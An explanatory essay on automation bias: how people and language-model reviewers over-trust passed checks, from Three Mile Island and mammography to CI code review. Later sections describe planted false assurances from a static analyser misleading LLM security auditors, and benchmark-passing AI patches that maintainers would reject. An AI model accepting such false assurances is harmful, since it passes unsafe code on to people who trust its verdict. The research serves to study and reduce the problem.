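The NTSB traced the dead power supply more closely than any failure has been traced in a simulated-cockpit experiment. But investigators study flights that crashed, and nobody counts the flights on which a pilot correctly trusted a silent alarm. If pilots rely on the alarm on every flight, they will have relied on it before nearly every crash of this kind and before thousands of uneventful take-offs. So finding that a crew relied on a silent alarm wouldn't show that doing so was unreasonable, or how often such reliance goes wrong.

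Reports of lesser incidents supply a few of the cases that accident investigations miss, though only those that somebody thought worth reporting. At Davis-Besse, a stuck valve did no serious harm. CIAIAC collected other cases of wrongly configured take-offs, including reports to a NASA database.

Investigators can more easily establish how an indicator's circuit worked than what its operators believed. The operators at Three Mile Island survived and could explain what they had thought, but by then they knew the outcome. At Detroit, investigators had to infer the pilots' beliefs from what the pilots said and how they flew. Official conclusions can also be disputed. COPAC's *Revisión Independiente* (2012), from Spain's professional body for airline pilots, argued that parts of the Spanair report encouraged a mistaken reading of its conclusions and that the report failed to serve the purpose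 of an accident investigation.

### Bad indicators or biased people?

Poor design explains much of what happened, even without automation bias. A light connected to the valve itself, rather than to the signal, would have shown the operators at Three Mile Island whether the valve was closed. At Northwest, anyone who trusted the fail light had a false belief about what it covered, but they had good grounds for that belief because it matched the manufacturer's approved analysis.

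Design also explains much of why the operators at Three Mile Island stuck to their belief for two hours, given the flood of alarms and the indicators behind the panel. Poor training and procedures may account for much of the rest.

Organisations also influence how far people trust their equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a set of case studies from a Georgetown University research centre, compares two similar American missile-defence systems. The Army's guidance told crews to run its Patriot system in automatic mode by default, and critics described their training as rote drills. In 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in all. In some of these incidents, firing required a person's approval, and that person approved a shot at a wrongly identified target. The Navy put more weight on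 human judgement with its AEGIS system, but in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that AEGIS had correctly identified as civilian, killing nearly 300 people. On interface design, the paper cites the Air France crash of 2009, in which a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise a stall even though the aircraft was warning of it. These cases mostly concern alarms and targets rather than passed checks, and a handful of disasters can't show which policy is safer, but they make it harder to attribute such errors only to the person at the controls.

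Design and bias can work together, since a misleading indicator does more damage when the person reading it has stopped looking elsewhere. The students in Skitka's study missed events even though their gauges were accurate and they knew the aid could fail, so bad indicators can't fully explain every case. But that evidence comes from comparing them with students who had no aid. There is no such comparison for Three Mile Island, so nobody can know how long the same operators would have taken to find the leak if the panel had no light for the valve.

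## Why do people read more into a pass than it says?

Three Mile Island shows how hard it is to tell afterwards why someone trusted an indicator. Researchers have proposed several explanations for misplaced trust in an automated check, and each predicts something the others don't.

| Explanation | Why the person misses the hazard | Finding that would single it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | They look at less of the other information, or look without taking it in | People who know the check's limits still miss the hazard, and can't report readings they had on screen |
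| Experience | The check has been right many times | Misses rise with the number of correct passes, though the task stays the same |
| Inference | They think the check covers more, or catches more, than it does | An accurate description of the check removes the misses, though workload and rewards stay the same |
| Cost | Looking takes effort they would rather save | Misses fall when looking gets easier or a miss gets more expensive |
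| Responsibility | They feel the machine shares the blame | Misses fall when the person alone must answer for the result, though looking is no easier |

Only the inference explanation requires a false belief about the check. Someone who is distracted or saving effort can miss the same hazard while knowing that the check is fallible. Several explanations may hold at once, since a long run of correct passes could raise a person's expectations and lower their attention.

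### Looking less, and looking without seeing

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, links complacency to competition for attention. Complacency arises when people supervise an automated task while doing manual ones. They may then open fewer of the screens that would reveal a problem, or open them without taking in what is there.

To separate those two possibilities, researchers need a record of what people looked at. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment that kept one, in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An alarm came on when something broke, and for three of the four groups an automated aid also named the fault. One version of the aid did only that, a second also listed the repair steps, and a third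 carried them out once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The screen hid each reading until a student clicked on it, so the log showed which readings they had checked.

The students had trained for hours and passed a test on the system. The researchers had warned the aided groups to check every diagnosis, and those students opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed to do so. But after 18 correct diagnoses the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Of the 14 students working without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The amount of work the aid took over made no significant difference.

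Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had on ordinary faults.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after each student responded to a wrong diagnosis from the aid and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six of them hadn't opened everything they needed to check the diagnosis. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't give a clear reason for following it. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four had similar trouble remembering.

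Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to reject it. A rule that reviewers must open every relevant file would not have stopped those 16. The proportion may well differ elsewhere, since in earlier experiments with the same kind of task, most students who made this error hadn't checked properly.

Inattention may not explain all 16. Three of the students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low. The aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they may have seen, or later remembered, what the aid had led them to expect. Manzey and colleagues think such a bias unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. That argument seems weak, because a strong expectation can distort how people perceive even a clear reading.

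These were also commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat wrong advice and missing advice as different failures in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, and associate only missing advice with complacency. The prescribing experiment is closer to a pass, and judging by its log, participants looked less and also looked less effectively.

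### Long runs of success

A person who skips a check and comes to no harm has a reason to skip it again. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a loop in which each success raises trust and reduces checking, and the lack of bad results then reinforces the reduced checking. A failure should have a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

Their second experiment tested both parts of this. Some students saw the aid fail on the first fault and others didn't. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end.

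| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing a single early failure made students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 who had seen one followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4%, against 92.0%), and continued to do so until the end, even as their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered.

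The length of the run made no significant difference, and the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis was slightly lower after 20 correct ones than after five. This supports the experience explanation less than expected. But all the students had practised with an aid that was always right, so even those in the shorter run already had some experience with a reliable aid, and the longer run lasted only about two hours. Using a monitor for a year without ever seeing it make a mistake might still have an effect.

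In the first experiment, checking did decline with experience, but only for readings that were useful rather than strictly necessary. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient, and in their task it was, because the students knew which readings could confirm or rule out each fault. Checking less would be riskier for someone whose automated check doesn't cover every hazard. If they stop looking at information that has no bearing on the check's result, they may miss the only sign of a hazard it doesn't cover.

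People might also become less attentive without changing what they believe about the check. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* uses a network of simple connected units to simulate how people perform under automation. The simulation reproduces the basic decline in monitoring and the effects of task complexity, variation in the automation's reliability, and occasionally returning control to the person. A simple learning process is therefore a plausible cause, though other processes might produce the same pattern.

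### A wrong picture of the check

The inference explanation doesn't fit the students in these experiments, who knew which readings mattered and knew that the aid could be wrong. It fits the MD-82's fail light much better. The manufacturer, the regulator and Northwest's training manager all had time to think about the light and still believed it would indicate a loss of power.

More attention would not have helped them, because they had no reason to doubt what they believed. The same could happen to a careful software reviewer who wrongly thinks that a set of automated tests covers security flaws. The reviewer reads every result, correctly sees that all the tests passed, and moves on to look for other kinds of problem. Rereading the results wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the reviewer is wrong about what the tests cover, not about whether they passed.

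The attention and inference explanations therefore predict different patterns of misses. A distracted reviewer should do worse on many kinds of hazard, and should improve when they have fewer other tasks. A reviewer who misunderstands what the check covers should mainly miss the hazards it seems to have dealt with, however much time they have. There is some evidence for each explanation. Skitka's students underestimated their aid and still watched the gauges too little, which fits the attention explanation. The software didn't measurably harm the airport screeners' search for guns and knives, which fits the inference explanation if the screeners knew what the red frames covered.

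A vague idea of a check's scope may be as harmful as a wrong one. If someone has never asked what the check covers, their trust in it has little of what Lee and See call functional specificity, and they won't notice when a hazard falls outside it.

### Effort and blame

The students' logs also show that they checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis took two readings to verify and 93.1% when it took three or four. When they also had to intervene in the system to rule out another fault, they completed 91.1% of the steps. On these hardest cases, the students whose aid would carry out the repair for them skipped the most steps, usually the interventions.

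Those are small reductions, and some may have been sensible given how often the aid was right. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students a blurred picture of nine digits for one second and asked them to decide whether it contained a 3. An automated cue indicated "target" or "no target". Students gained ten points for a right decision, lost ten for a wrong one, and gave up two to look again. A second look therefore improved their expected score only if it raised the chance of a right decision by more than ten percentage points.

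Half the students believed they were doing a version of cancer screening with an alarm system, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points at stake were the same, but the cancer group paid for a second look more often, and the difference was larger after "no target" cues than after "target" cues. People seem to accept an all-clear less readily when a miss sounds worse, even if the check is just as accurate and a mistake loses them no more points. Neither inattention nor a misunderstanding of the check easily explains this. However, the tissue version also renamed the cues "tissue A" and "tissue B", so those students never saw a cue worded as an all-clear.

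The effect of responsibility is harder to isolate. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, suggest that having a tool available can lead people to hand over responsibility to it, even if they don't trust it. They compare this to social loafing, in which people in groups leave the effort to others. They expect it mostly in uncertain cases where better information is lacking, and cite their own results on hard-to-detect cancers. Those results come from the 2004 mammography comparison. The readers with the software recalled fewer cases of every type, so the results can't establish that anyone was shifting responsibility. Experiments that make people answer for their decisions are a better test.

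### Why "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cure

Alberdi and colleagues object to calling these errors over-reliance or complacency, because both words imply that the person trusted the machine too much and should try harder. People can miss more with a computer's help than without it, even when they don't trust the computer.

Highly sensitive mammography software marks many harmless spots, and explaining each one away leaves a radiologist less time for the rest of the image. The radiologist may therefore miss an unmarked cancer without having treated the missing mark as reassurance. They could even do worse on cancers that the software marks correctly, especially if a true mark sits among several obviously false ones. This might help explain why the steepest fall in the 2013 analysis of skilled readers was for a cancer the software had marked.

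A second cause is the limit on how many patients a clinic can recall. If the software's marks lead to more recalls, a radiologist has to be stricter about some cases to keep the total manageable, and the unmarked ones are an obvious choice. The radiologist then needs stronger evidence than before to recall an unmarked case, perhaps without noticing the change. This may still be a good trade overall, with more cancers found and a few missed that would have been caught before.

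A remedy for one cause may not work for another. Suppose a hospital requires radiologists to record a decision before they see the software's marks. This should help those who search less because they expect the software to point things out. It may not help those who search carefully but now want stronger evidence before recalling a patient in a borderline case. The extra step could make matters worse for radiologists who are short of time.

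Alberdi and colleagues base these possible causes on earlier research and their own work on mammography, but they don't estimate how common each one is. The explanation involving false marks also applies less to a check whose only output is a green tick, because it produces no marks to explain away. Still, their argument is a good reason not to infer why someone missed a hazard from the miss alone. Neville Moray, a researcher on human monitoring, has similarly complained that operators are blamed for complacency when the fault is often in their tools.

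### False alarms and trust in silence

In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, people relied less on the all-clear when more of the alarms were false. But when the alarms were right 90% of the time, people's response to them did not measurably differ whether the all-clear was right 75% or 95% of the time. Each group had only 15 students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Earlier experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had found the same asymmetry. False alarms weakened both people's response to alarms and their reliance on the absence of an alarm, while misses weakened only that reliance. The asymmetry remained when Wiczorek and colleagues showed a coloured cue for both alarms and all-clears and told students after every picture whether they had been right. This counts against the proposal that it arises because people notice false alarms more easily than misses.

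People may instead be so anxious about missing something that they check for themselves whenever they doubt the system. The experiment that charged students for a second look gives this some support. Even when "target" and "no target" cues were equally accurate, students double-checked "no target" more often. In the cancer version, students whose system gave many false alarms often double-checked both kinds of cue. Wiczorek and Meyer interpret this as the same asymmetry, but the statistical interaction that would have confirmed the full pattern was not significant.

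Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, predicted what looks like the opposite, that a system prone to false alarms would *increase* reliance on its silence. Student pilots did a steering task while watching a traffic display that warned of possible collisions. The simple version of the warning made ten false alarms and ten misses per 80 aircraft in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and four misses in another. With more false alarms, the pilots responded less readily to warnings and steered better, as they would if they felt free to ignore the display while it was silent.

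The two sets of results are compatible. Wiczorek and colleagues changed the accuracy of the alarms but not of the all-clear. Wickens and Colcombe made the system more sensitive, which changed both. Silence was right 71% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second, so the pilots had good reason to rely on it more. As Wickens and Colcombe point out, the pilots may also have steered better simply because they were ignoring some of the alarms.

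If people behave as they did in these experiments, they will trust a check's passes more when it almost never raises a false alarm, even if it also misses more hazards. Take the earlier example with full coverage, in which 5% of systems have a hazard and the check catches 90% of hazards and flags 5% of sound systems. Suppose users complain about the false alarms, and the developers make the check less sensitive, so that it catches 60% of hazards and flags only 0.5% of sound systems. The share of alarms that are right rises from 49% to 86%, but the chance that a passing system has a hazard also rises, from 0.55% to about 2.1%.

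That prediction is uncertain because the experiments with digits can't show whether people react to the share of alarms that are false or to the number of false alarms they have to put up with. Half the pictures contained a target and a cue appeared with every one, and the share and the number rose together. The two can differ in practice. If a monitor raises only two alarms a year and both are false, its share of false alarms is as high as possible, but people are rarely interrupted.

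### Workload, time pressure and expertise

If attention is the cause, heavier workloads should increase reliance on a check. According to Wickens and Colcombe, people sometimes keep using an aid that is right less than about three-quarters of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. Alberdi and colleagues report Wickens and Dixon's explanation that people under heavy load know the aid is poor but use it anyway to save effort for other tasks. That would be a deliberate choice, so it fits an explanation based on saving effort as well as one based on attention. In the prescribing experiment, though, extra workload made no significant difference.

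Time pressure can come from the design of the check itself. In the life-support experiment, students whose aid would carry out the repair took 21 seconds on average to identify a fault, compared with 28 for the other aided groups. They could save time by confirming quickly. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid waited for a fixed period before acting so that the person could veto it. People with that aid spent more time cross-checking than those with a simpler one. A fixed wait may encourage checking because approving quickly saves no time. But the aids in that study differed in other ways, and Manzey and colleagues caution that practice effects also make its results hard to interpret.

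Expertise helps in some respects. Schriver and colleagues found that experts gave more attention to the cues that revealed a failure, and that people who did so made more accurate decisions. But in a study by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots handled ice on the aircraft worse with an inaccurate aid than with none, even though the feel of the controls contradicted its advice. In another simulator study, pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong, so professional experience doesn't guarantee that people take in what they look at.

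## Do code reviewers, human and AI, look less closely when automated checks pass?

A programmer proposes a change to shared software in a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the change becomes part of the program. With continuous integration (CI), automated checks run on every pull request, and the reviewer sees a green mark beside the change if they pass.

Code reviewers are a useful group for studying over-reading because they constantly see checks pass and are responsible for much that the checks don't cover. Field studies show that reviewers comment less once a project has automated tests, but don't show that they miss more problems. The best-controlled evidence is on AI reviewers, most of which accept a false assurance from another tool more readily than a false alarm.

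### What a green mark covers

A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It covers only the behaviour somebody wrote a test for. If a program that splits a restaurant bill has tests for two and three diners, passing them is no evidence of how it handles zero diners.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it and look for known kinds of error, such as reading past the end of a list. A clean report covers only the errors the tool looks for, in the parts of the program it can analyze. It may show that a web page handles passwords without a familiar coding mistake, but it can't show whether the page should ask for a password.

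Much of what reviewers care about falls outside automated checks. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), after these checks became common, teams still used their own judgment to assess architecture, naming, clarity, whether a change meets its requirements and how it affects the rest of the system.

Many teams now require automated checks to pass before a person reviews a change. One developer quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said, "we do not even start reviews before CI is green". On such a team, every change that reaches a reviewer has passed the checks, so reviewers can't use a pass to decide which changes need more care.

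### Fewer comments after projects adopt automated tests

*The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) examined whether reviewers spend more time on the harder problems that tests can't assess once tests take over the routine work. In the 685 GitHub projects studied, people discussed pull requests less after the projects adopted Travis-CI, then the most popular CI service on the site. The number of times programmers updated their pull requests didn't explain the decrease. Cassee and colleagues concluded that developers were doing the same amount of work with less communication.

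This could mean that reviewers had less need to comment, since failed tests now reveal problems that reviewers once had to point out. It could also mean that reviewers were looking less closely. Either would reduce the total number of comments, so that total can't distinguish between them. But comments about matters that the tests don't cover, such as design, should hold steady or increase if reviewers simply have less routine work, and decrease if they are looking less closely.

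Some evidence favours the first reading. Vasilescu and Yu found in historical GitHub data that projects with CI could accept more outside contributions without an observable fall in code quality. But quality could have held up because tests caught more faults while reviewers caught fewer. The survey on delivery times included 578 remarks about CI and code review. In 58% of them, developers said that CI affected reviewing, and in 25 remarks they mentioned better focus, for example on logic, security and design. These are developers' own impressions, and those who had become less attentive might not have noticed the change.

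Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, analysed about 578,000 automated builds and found that successful builds were more likely than failed ones to bring new reviewers into a pull request. A passing build evidently doesn't stop people from starting a review. But if a team waits for builds to pass before reviewing, we would expect this pattern whether or not the reviews are thorough.

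Reviewers also often don't discuss issues that no test covers. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study of changes that noticeably affected a program's architecture, in which only 31% of the reviews discussed that effect. The study didn't compare these reviews with ones done without passing checks, so it can't show whether passing checks were the reason. It does suggest that managers shouldn't assume reviewers will deal with whatever the tests leave out.

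Comments are a poor measure of attention. Human discussion also fell after some projects adopted bots that comment on pull requests, but It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021) points out that these projects were also merging changes faster, which left less time for comments. The researchers also couldn't see conversations by email or chat. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined "silent" pull requests written by AI. Maintainers accepted some and rejected others, so a lack of discussion doesn't always mean that the reviewer approved. The accepted and rejected pull requests scored much the same on three measures of the code.

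Comment rates can fall for reasons that have little to do with tests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source repositories for AI research, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have declined, whether or not the changes show traces of AI authorship. The paper treats this as a sign of reduced attention, which is plausible if people have more code to review. A researcher who compared the same repositories before and after they adopted a new test could easily attribute the decline to the test.

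Eye tracking would measure attention more directly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it to study developers reviewing code labelled as the work of a language model, and found that they gave the code the same scrutiny but more time. But the label described who wrote the code, not whether it had passed any checks. To measure the effect of a pass, researchers could plant design and security flaws that the tests don't cover, show a green mark to a random half of the reviewers, and count the flaws each half finds. None of the field studies could do this.

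### Reviewers who start from an automated review

Experiments with automated review comments come closer to that design. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. In a third of the reviews, developers worked from scratch. In another third, they started from a ChatGPT review, which pointed out 42% of the planted problems on average. In the rest, they received a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automated.

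Developers who worked from scratch found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also reported a median of 50%, so they had added little to that review. One bug that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

If developers had searched as thoroughly as before, and their misses had been unrelated to ChatGPT's, the two together should have found about 71%. The shortfall could have occurred even if developers searched just as thoroughly, but only if ChatGPT found almost nothing that they wouldn't have found anyway. That seems unlikely, because developers working from scratch varied a good deal in where they found problems.

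Other results also suggest a narrower search. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review added about 4.7 issues on average, compared with 7.7 in a review written from scratch. Together they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those without help. Both comparisons exaggerate the effect somewhat, because developers who started from the same list would keep many of the same comments and wouldn't need to report those issues again.

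The experiment was also too small to measure the net effect well. The estimated odds of finding a planted problem were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, but the standard error is large enough that the true odds with the review could have been half or twice the odds without it. A more precise test would look only at the problems ChatGPT missed and compare how often developers found them with and without its review.

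These developers don't seem to have felt reassured. They were no more confident in their reviews than when they worked alone, and they saved no time, even with the review that listed every planted problem. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to the effort of interpreting the comments and checking them against the code. The developers spent their time on the lines the list directed them to. The results therefore fit an explanation based on attention better than one based on a false belief about what the review covered.

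On real projects, an automated review may miss much more. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes but found only 10% of the problems the humans had raised. It is several generations old, and newer models probably do better. Still, a developer who examined only the lines it commented on would have missed most of the problems the human reviewers found.

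Some developers worry that reviewers look less closely when automated checks pass. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a review tool in industry, one respondent feared that reviewers would reason that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Such reviewers would clearly be taking a pass to cover more than the bot had checked. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had useful strategies for the other serious problems they reported with AI review, such as imprecise comments, but none for this one. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found practitioners divided over whether full automation would help or harm code quality. Some also thought that shallow reviewing leads to more shallow reviewing,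 since people who don't read code carefully never develop the skill to do so.

Developers' responses to automated comments suggest considerable scepticism. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which 60% to 70% of comments from language models remained unresolved. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Pull requests in that study also took longer to close on average. One would not expect these results if the tool had led people to approve changes without careful review.

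In Meyer's terms, people who ignore the tool's comments lack compliance, but they may still rely on the tool when it makes no comments. Someone might dismiss a bot's comments as too picky and therefore assume that it would have flagged anything serious. The experiments on false alarms suggest the opposite, since people who received many of them also trusted the all-clear less. An interviewee in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* expected people to ignore a review bot because its early versions had been so noisy. People who ignore the bot altogether can't be misled when it finds no problems.

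### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

The harm from trusting passing checks depends on how many bad changes pass them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patch passes its tests.

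For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The patches covered 95 problems, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

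The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their decisions were either inconsistent or stricter than the original ones. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

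Some of the rejected patches had messy code or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. Others didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The tests are supposed to detect those failures, and better tests could have caught some of them. Anyone who reads a benchmark score as the share of problems an AI can solve to a maintainer's satisfaction therefore overestimates both what the tests cover and how reliably they detect the faults they do cover.

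The tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them. Such failures don't seem to explain the gap, because when the maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

The maintainers didn't treat a passing grade as enough to accept a patch. They rejected many of the patches even though METR had told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. Every maintainer was told this, so the study can't show whether it made them more lenient. They were probably more careful than usual, because they could earn a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality.

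The size of the gap may differ for other projects or newer models. The sample has only four reviewers, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each AI had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after hearing the reviewer's objections, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR also found that benchmark scores had risen faster than acceptance rates, but considers this weak evidence because the difference largely disappeared among models that were the best available at their release.

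### AI reviewers and false assurances

Teams increasingly give the output of static analysis to a language model and ask it to judge whether the code is safe. The model then has the same job as a human overseer with an automated aid. In the preprint *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat such output when it is wrong. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, using 916 pairs of functions from real software. Each pair contained a function with a known security flaw and the same function after its programmers fixed it.

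Liu and Gao built their own analyser, which reports the risky operations in a function, such as reading an item from a list. For each one, it notes which safety conditions hold and which are missing. To create a false assurance, they replaced the warnings about the real flaw in a vulnerable function with invented guarantees. One invented guarantee was that line 12 checked a value, when that line contained only an instruction to leave the function. To create a false alarm, they claimed that a repaired function was missing a safeguard. A model could disprove either kind of note by reading the code.

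One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It judged ten functions correctly with true notes but incorrectly with false assurances, and only one the other way round. But it correctly cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%). The alarms seem to have made it look for the safeguard, which it then found.

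A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to be swayed by a false alarm, so accuracy alone can be misleading. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. A positive result means that false assurances were more persuasive than false alarms. Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and it was positive for six of the seven. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the new models, by 13 to 19 percentage points.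 False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. (They kept a time-stamped record of the prediction themselves, but no third party confirmed the date.)

The reduction of up to 19 points probably overstates the harm from the false assurance, because it is measured against true notes that warned the model about the real flaw. The model therefore lost a correct warning too. For deepseek-chat, true notes about the relevant operations had raised detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points over no notes, an increase that was not statistically significant. On that estimate, roughly half of its 11-point loss came from losing the warning. The seven new models never did the task without notes, so their losses can't be divided this way.

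The effect also varied between samples. When Liu and Gao pooled all the vulnerable functions they had tried with each of two models, false assurances reduced detection by 8 points for both models. This figure is a better guide to the typical effect than the largest one, although they hadn't planned to pool the samples.

### Whether the models could have known better

A false assurance may be harder to disprove than a false alarm, because a model can refute an alarm by finding one safeguard but has to establish that there isn't one to refute an assurance. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat to check the claims without judging the function. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During the audits, however, the DeepSeek models had rejected the false note in roughly half of their answers when it was an assurance and three-quarters when it was an alarm.

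The models could therefore refute most of the assurances but often didn't check them. Part of the gap may still be because false assurances were harder to refute than false alarms. In the 57 pairs where the researchers could compare both kinds of note, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm about the repaired function in 48 pairs, but every false assurance about the vulnerable function in only 36.

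A small pilot suggests that even accurate notes can make a model too ready to declare code safe. Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the first and cleared the second. It judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the same notes were presented as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list.

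This result comes closest in the study to showing a reviewer taking a pass to cover more than was tested, because the model seems to have treated a completed list of specific items as evidence about the whole function. The analyser's notes didn't cover everything that could be wrong, or any of the code that calls the function. But the difference amounts to four or five pairs with one model, so it justifies little more than a larger experiment.

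### Checking the assurance separately

As a remedy, Liu and Gao tried several ways of telling the model not to trust the notes, then moved the checking into a separate step. The table shows how each change affected deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions when the notes contained false assurances.

| Change to the notes or the procedure | Effect when first tried | Effect on new functions |
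| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, not significant | Not tested |
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | +18 points | +8 points, not significant |
| Check each claim separately and remove the refuted ones | +6 points, not significant | Not tested |
| Check each claim separately and show which ones the code refutes | +13 points | +12 points |

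Liu and Gao first chose to reword the assurances because that did best of four options on one set of functions. Some of its advantage was probably luck, and it no longer looked like the best solution when they tried it on 192 new pairs. They then developed more options on a separate set, chose one (showing the refuted claims), and tested it once on 300 unseen pairs. It raised detection from 54% to 66% and didn't reduce accuracy when the notes were true. With a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was only 6 points and could have been chance.

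Printing the relevant line of code beside each claim made no difference to the model, even when that line contradicted the claim. The model had to be asked to compare the two as a separate task. Some students in the life-support experiments also followed the aid despite having all the readings they needed.

Removing the assurances didn't restore detection either. This is consistent with the missing warning having caused some of the drop, because the notes still listed the risky operation but no longer identified it as a problem. Removing the assurances also lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

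### What a model's deference shows about people

Liu and Gao compare their results to automation bias in people, and the two are similar. Being told that someone has already checked gives a reader a reason to move on, whether the reader is a radiologist or a language model. But the causes may be quite different. Models don't get tired or share blame with a colleague, and the ones tested hadn't seen the tool succeed before. Liu and Gao suggest that training assistants to agree with users may also make them more willing to accept reassuring statements.

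The models' trust in assurances also depended partly on their instructions, because the standard prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's own code. People can make the same kind of error when a supplier overstates what a tool does. But the prompt can't explain the asymmetry, because it described the alarms as exact too, and the models questioned alarms much more than assurances.

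The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment double-checked all-clears more often than alarms, whereas the models scrutinised alarms more than assurances. The tasks have little in common, so this doesn't show that human code reviewers would differ from AI ones. But it does mean that researchers can't use language models in place of people to study how people interpret a passed check.

The results apply more directly to teams that use models as reviewers. If an analyser wrongly reports that a value is safe and the model accepts the report, the model repeats the analyser's mistake. A person who then sees a clean analysis and a "safe" verdict from the model may mistake them for two separate checks that agree.

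## Have passing AI evaluations been taken to show more than they tested?

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model may have dozens of good test results. Together they can look like a thorough examination even if every test left out the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have both described releasing a change after good results and then withdrawing it. Their accounts are the best evidence that people responsible for AI models sometimes take a pass to show more than was tested. Most of the other evidence shows only that someone used a test to make a broader claim than it covered, and that person may have had other reasons for the claim.

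### What an evaluation can leave out

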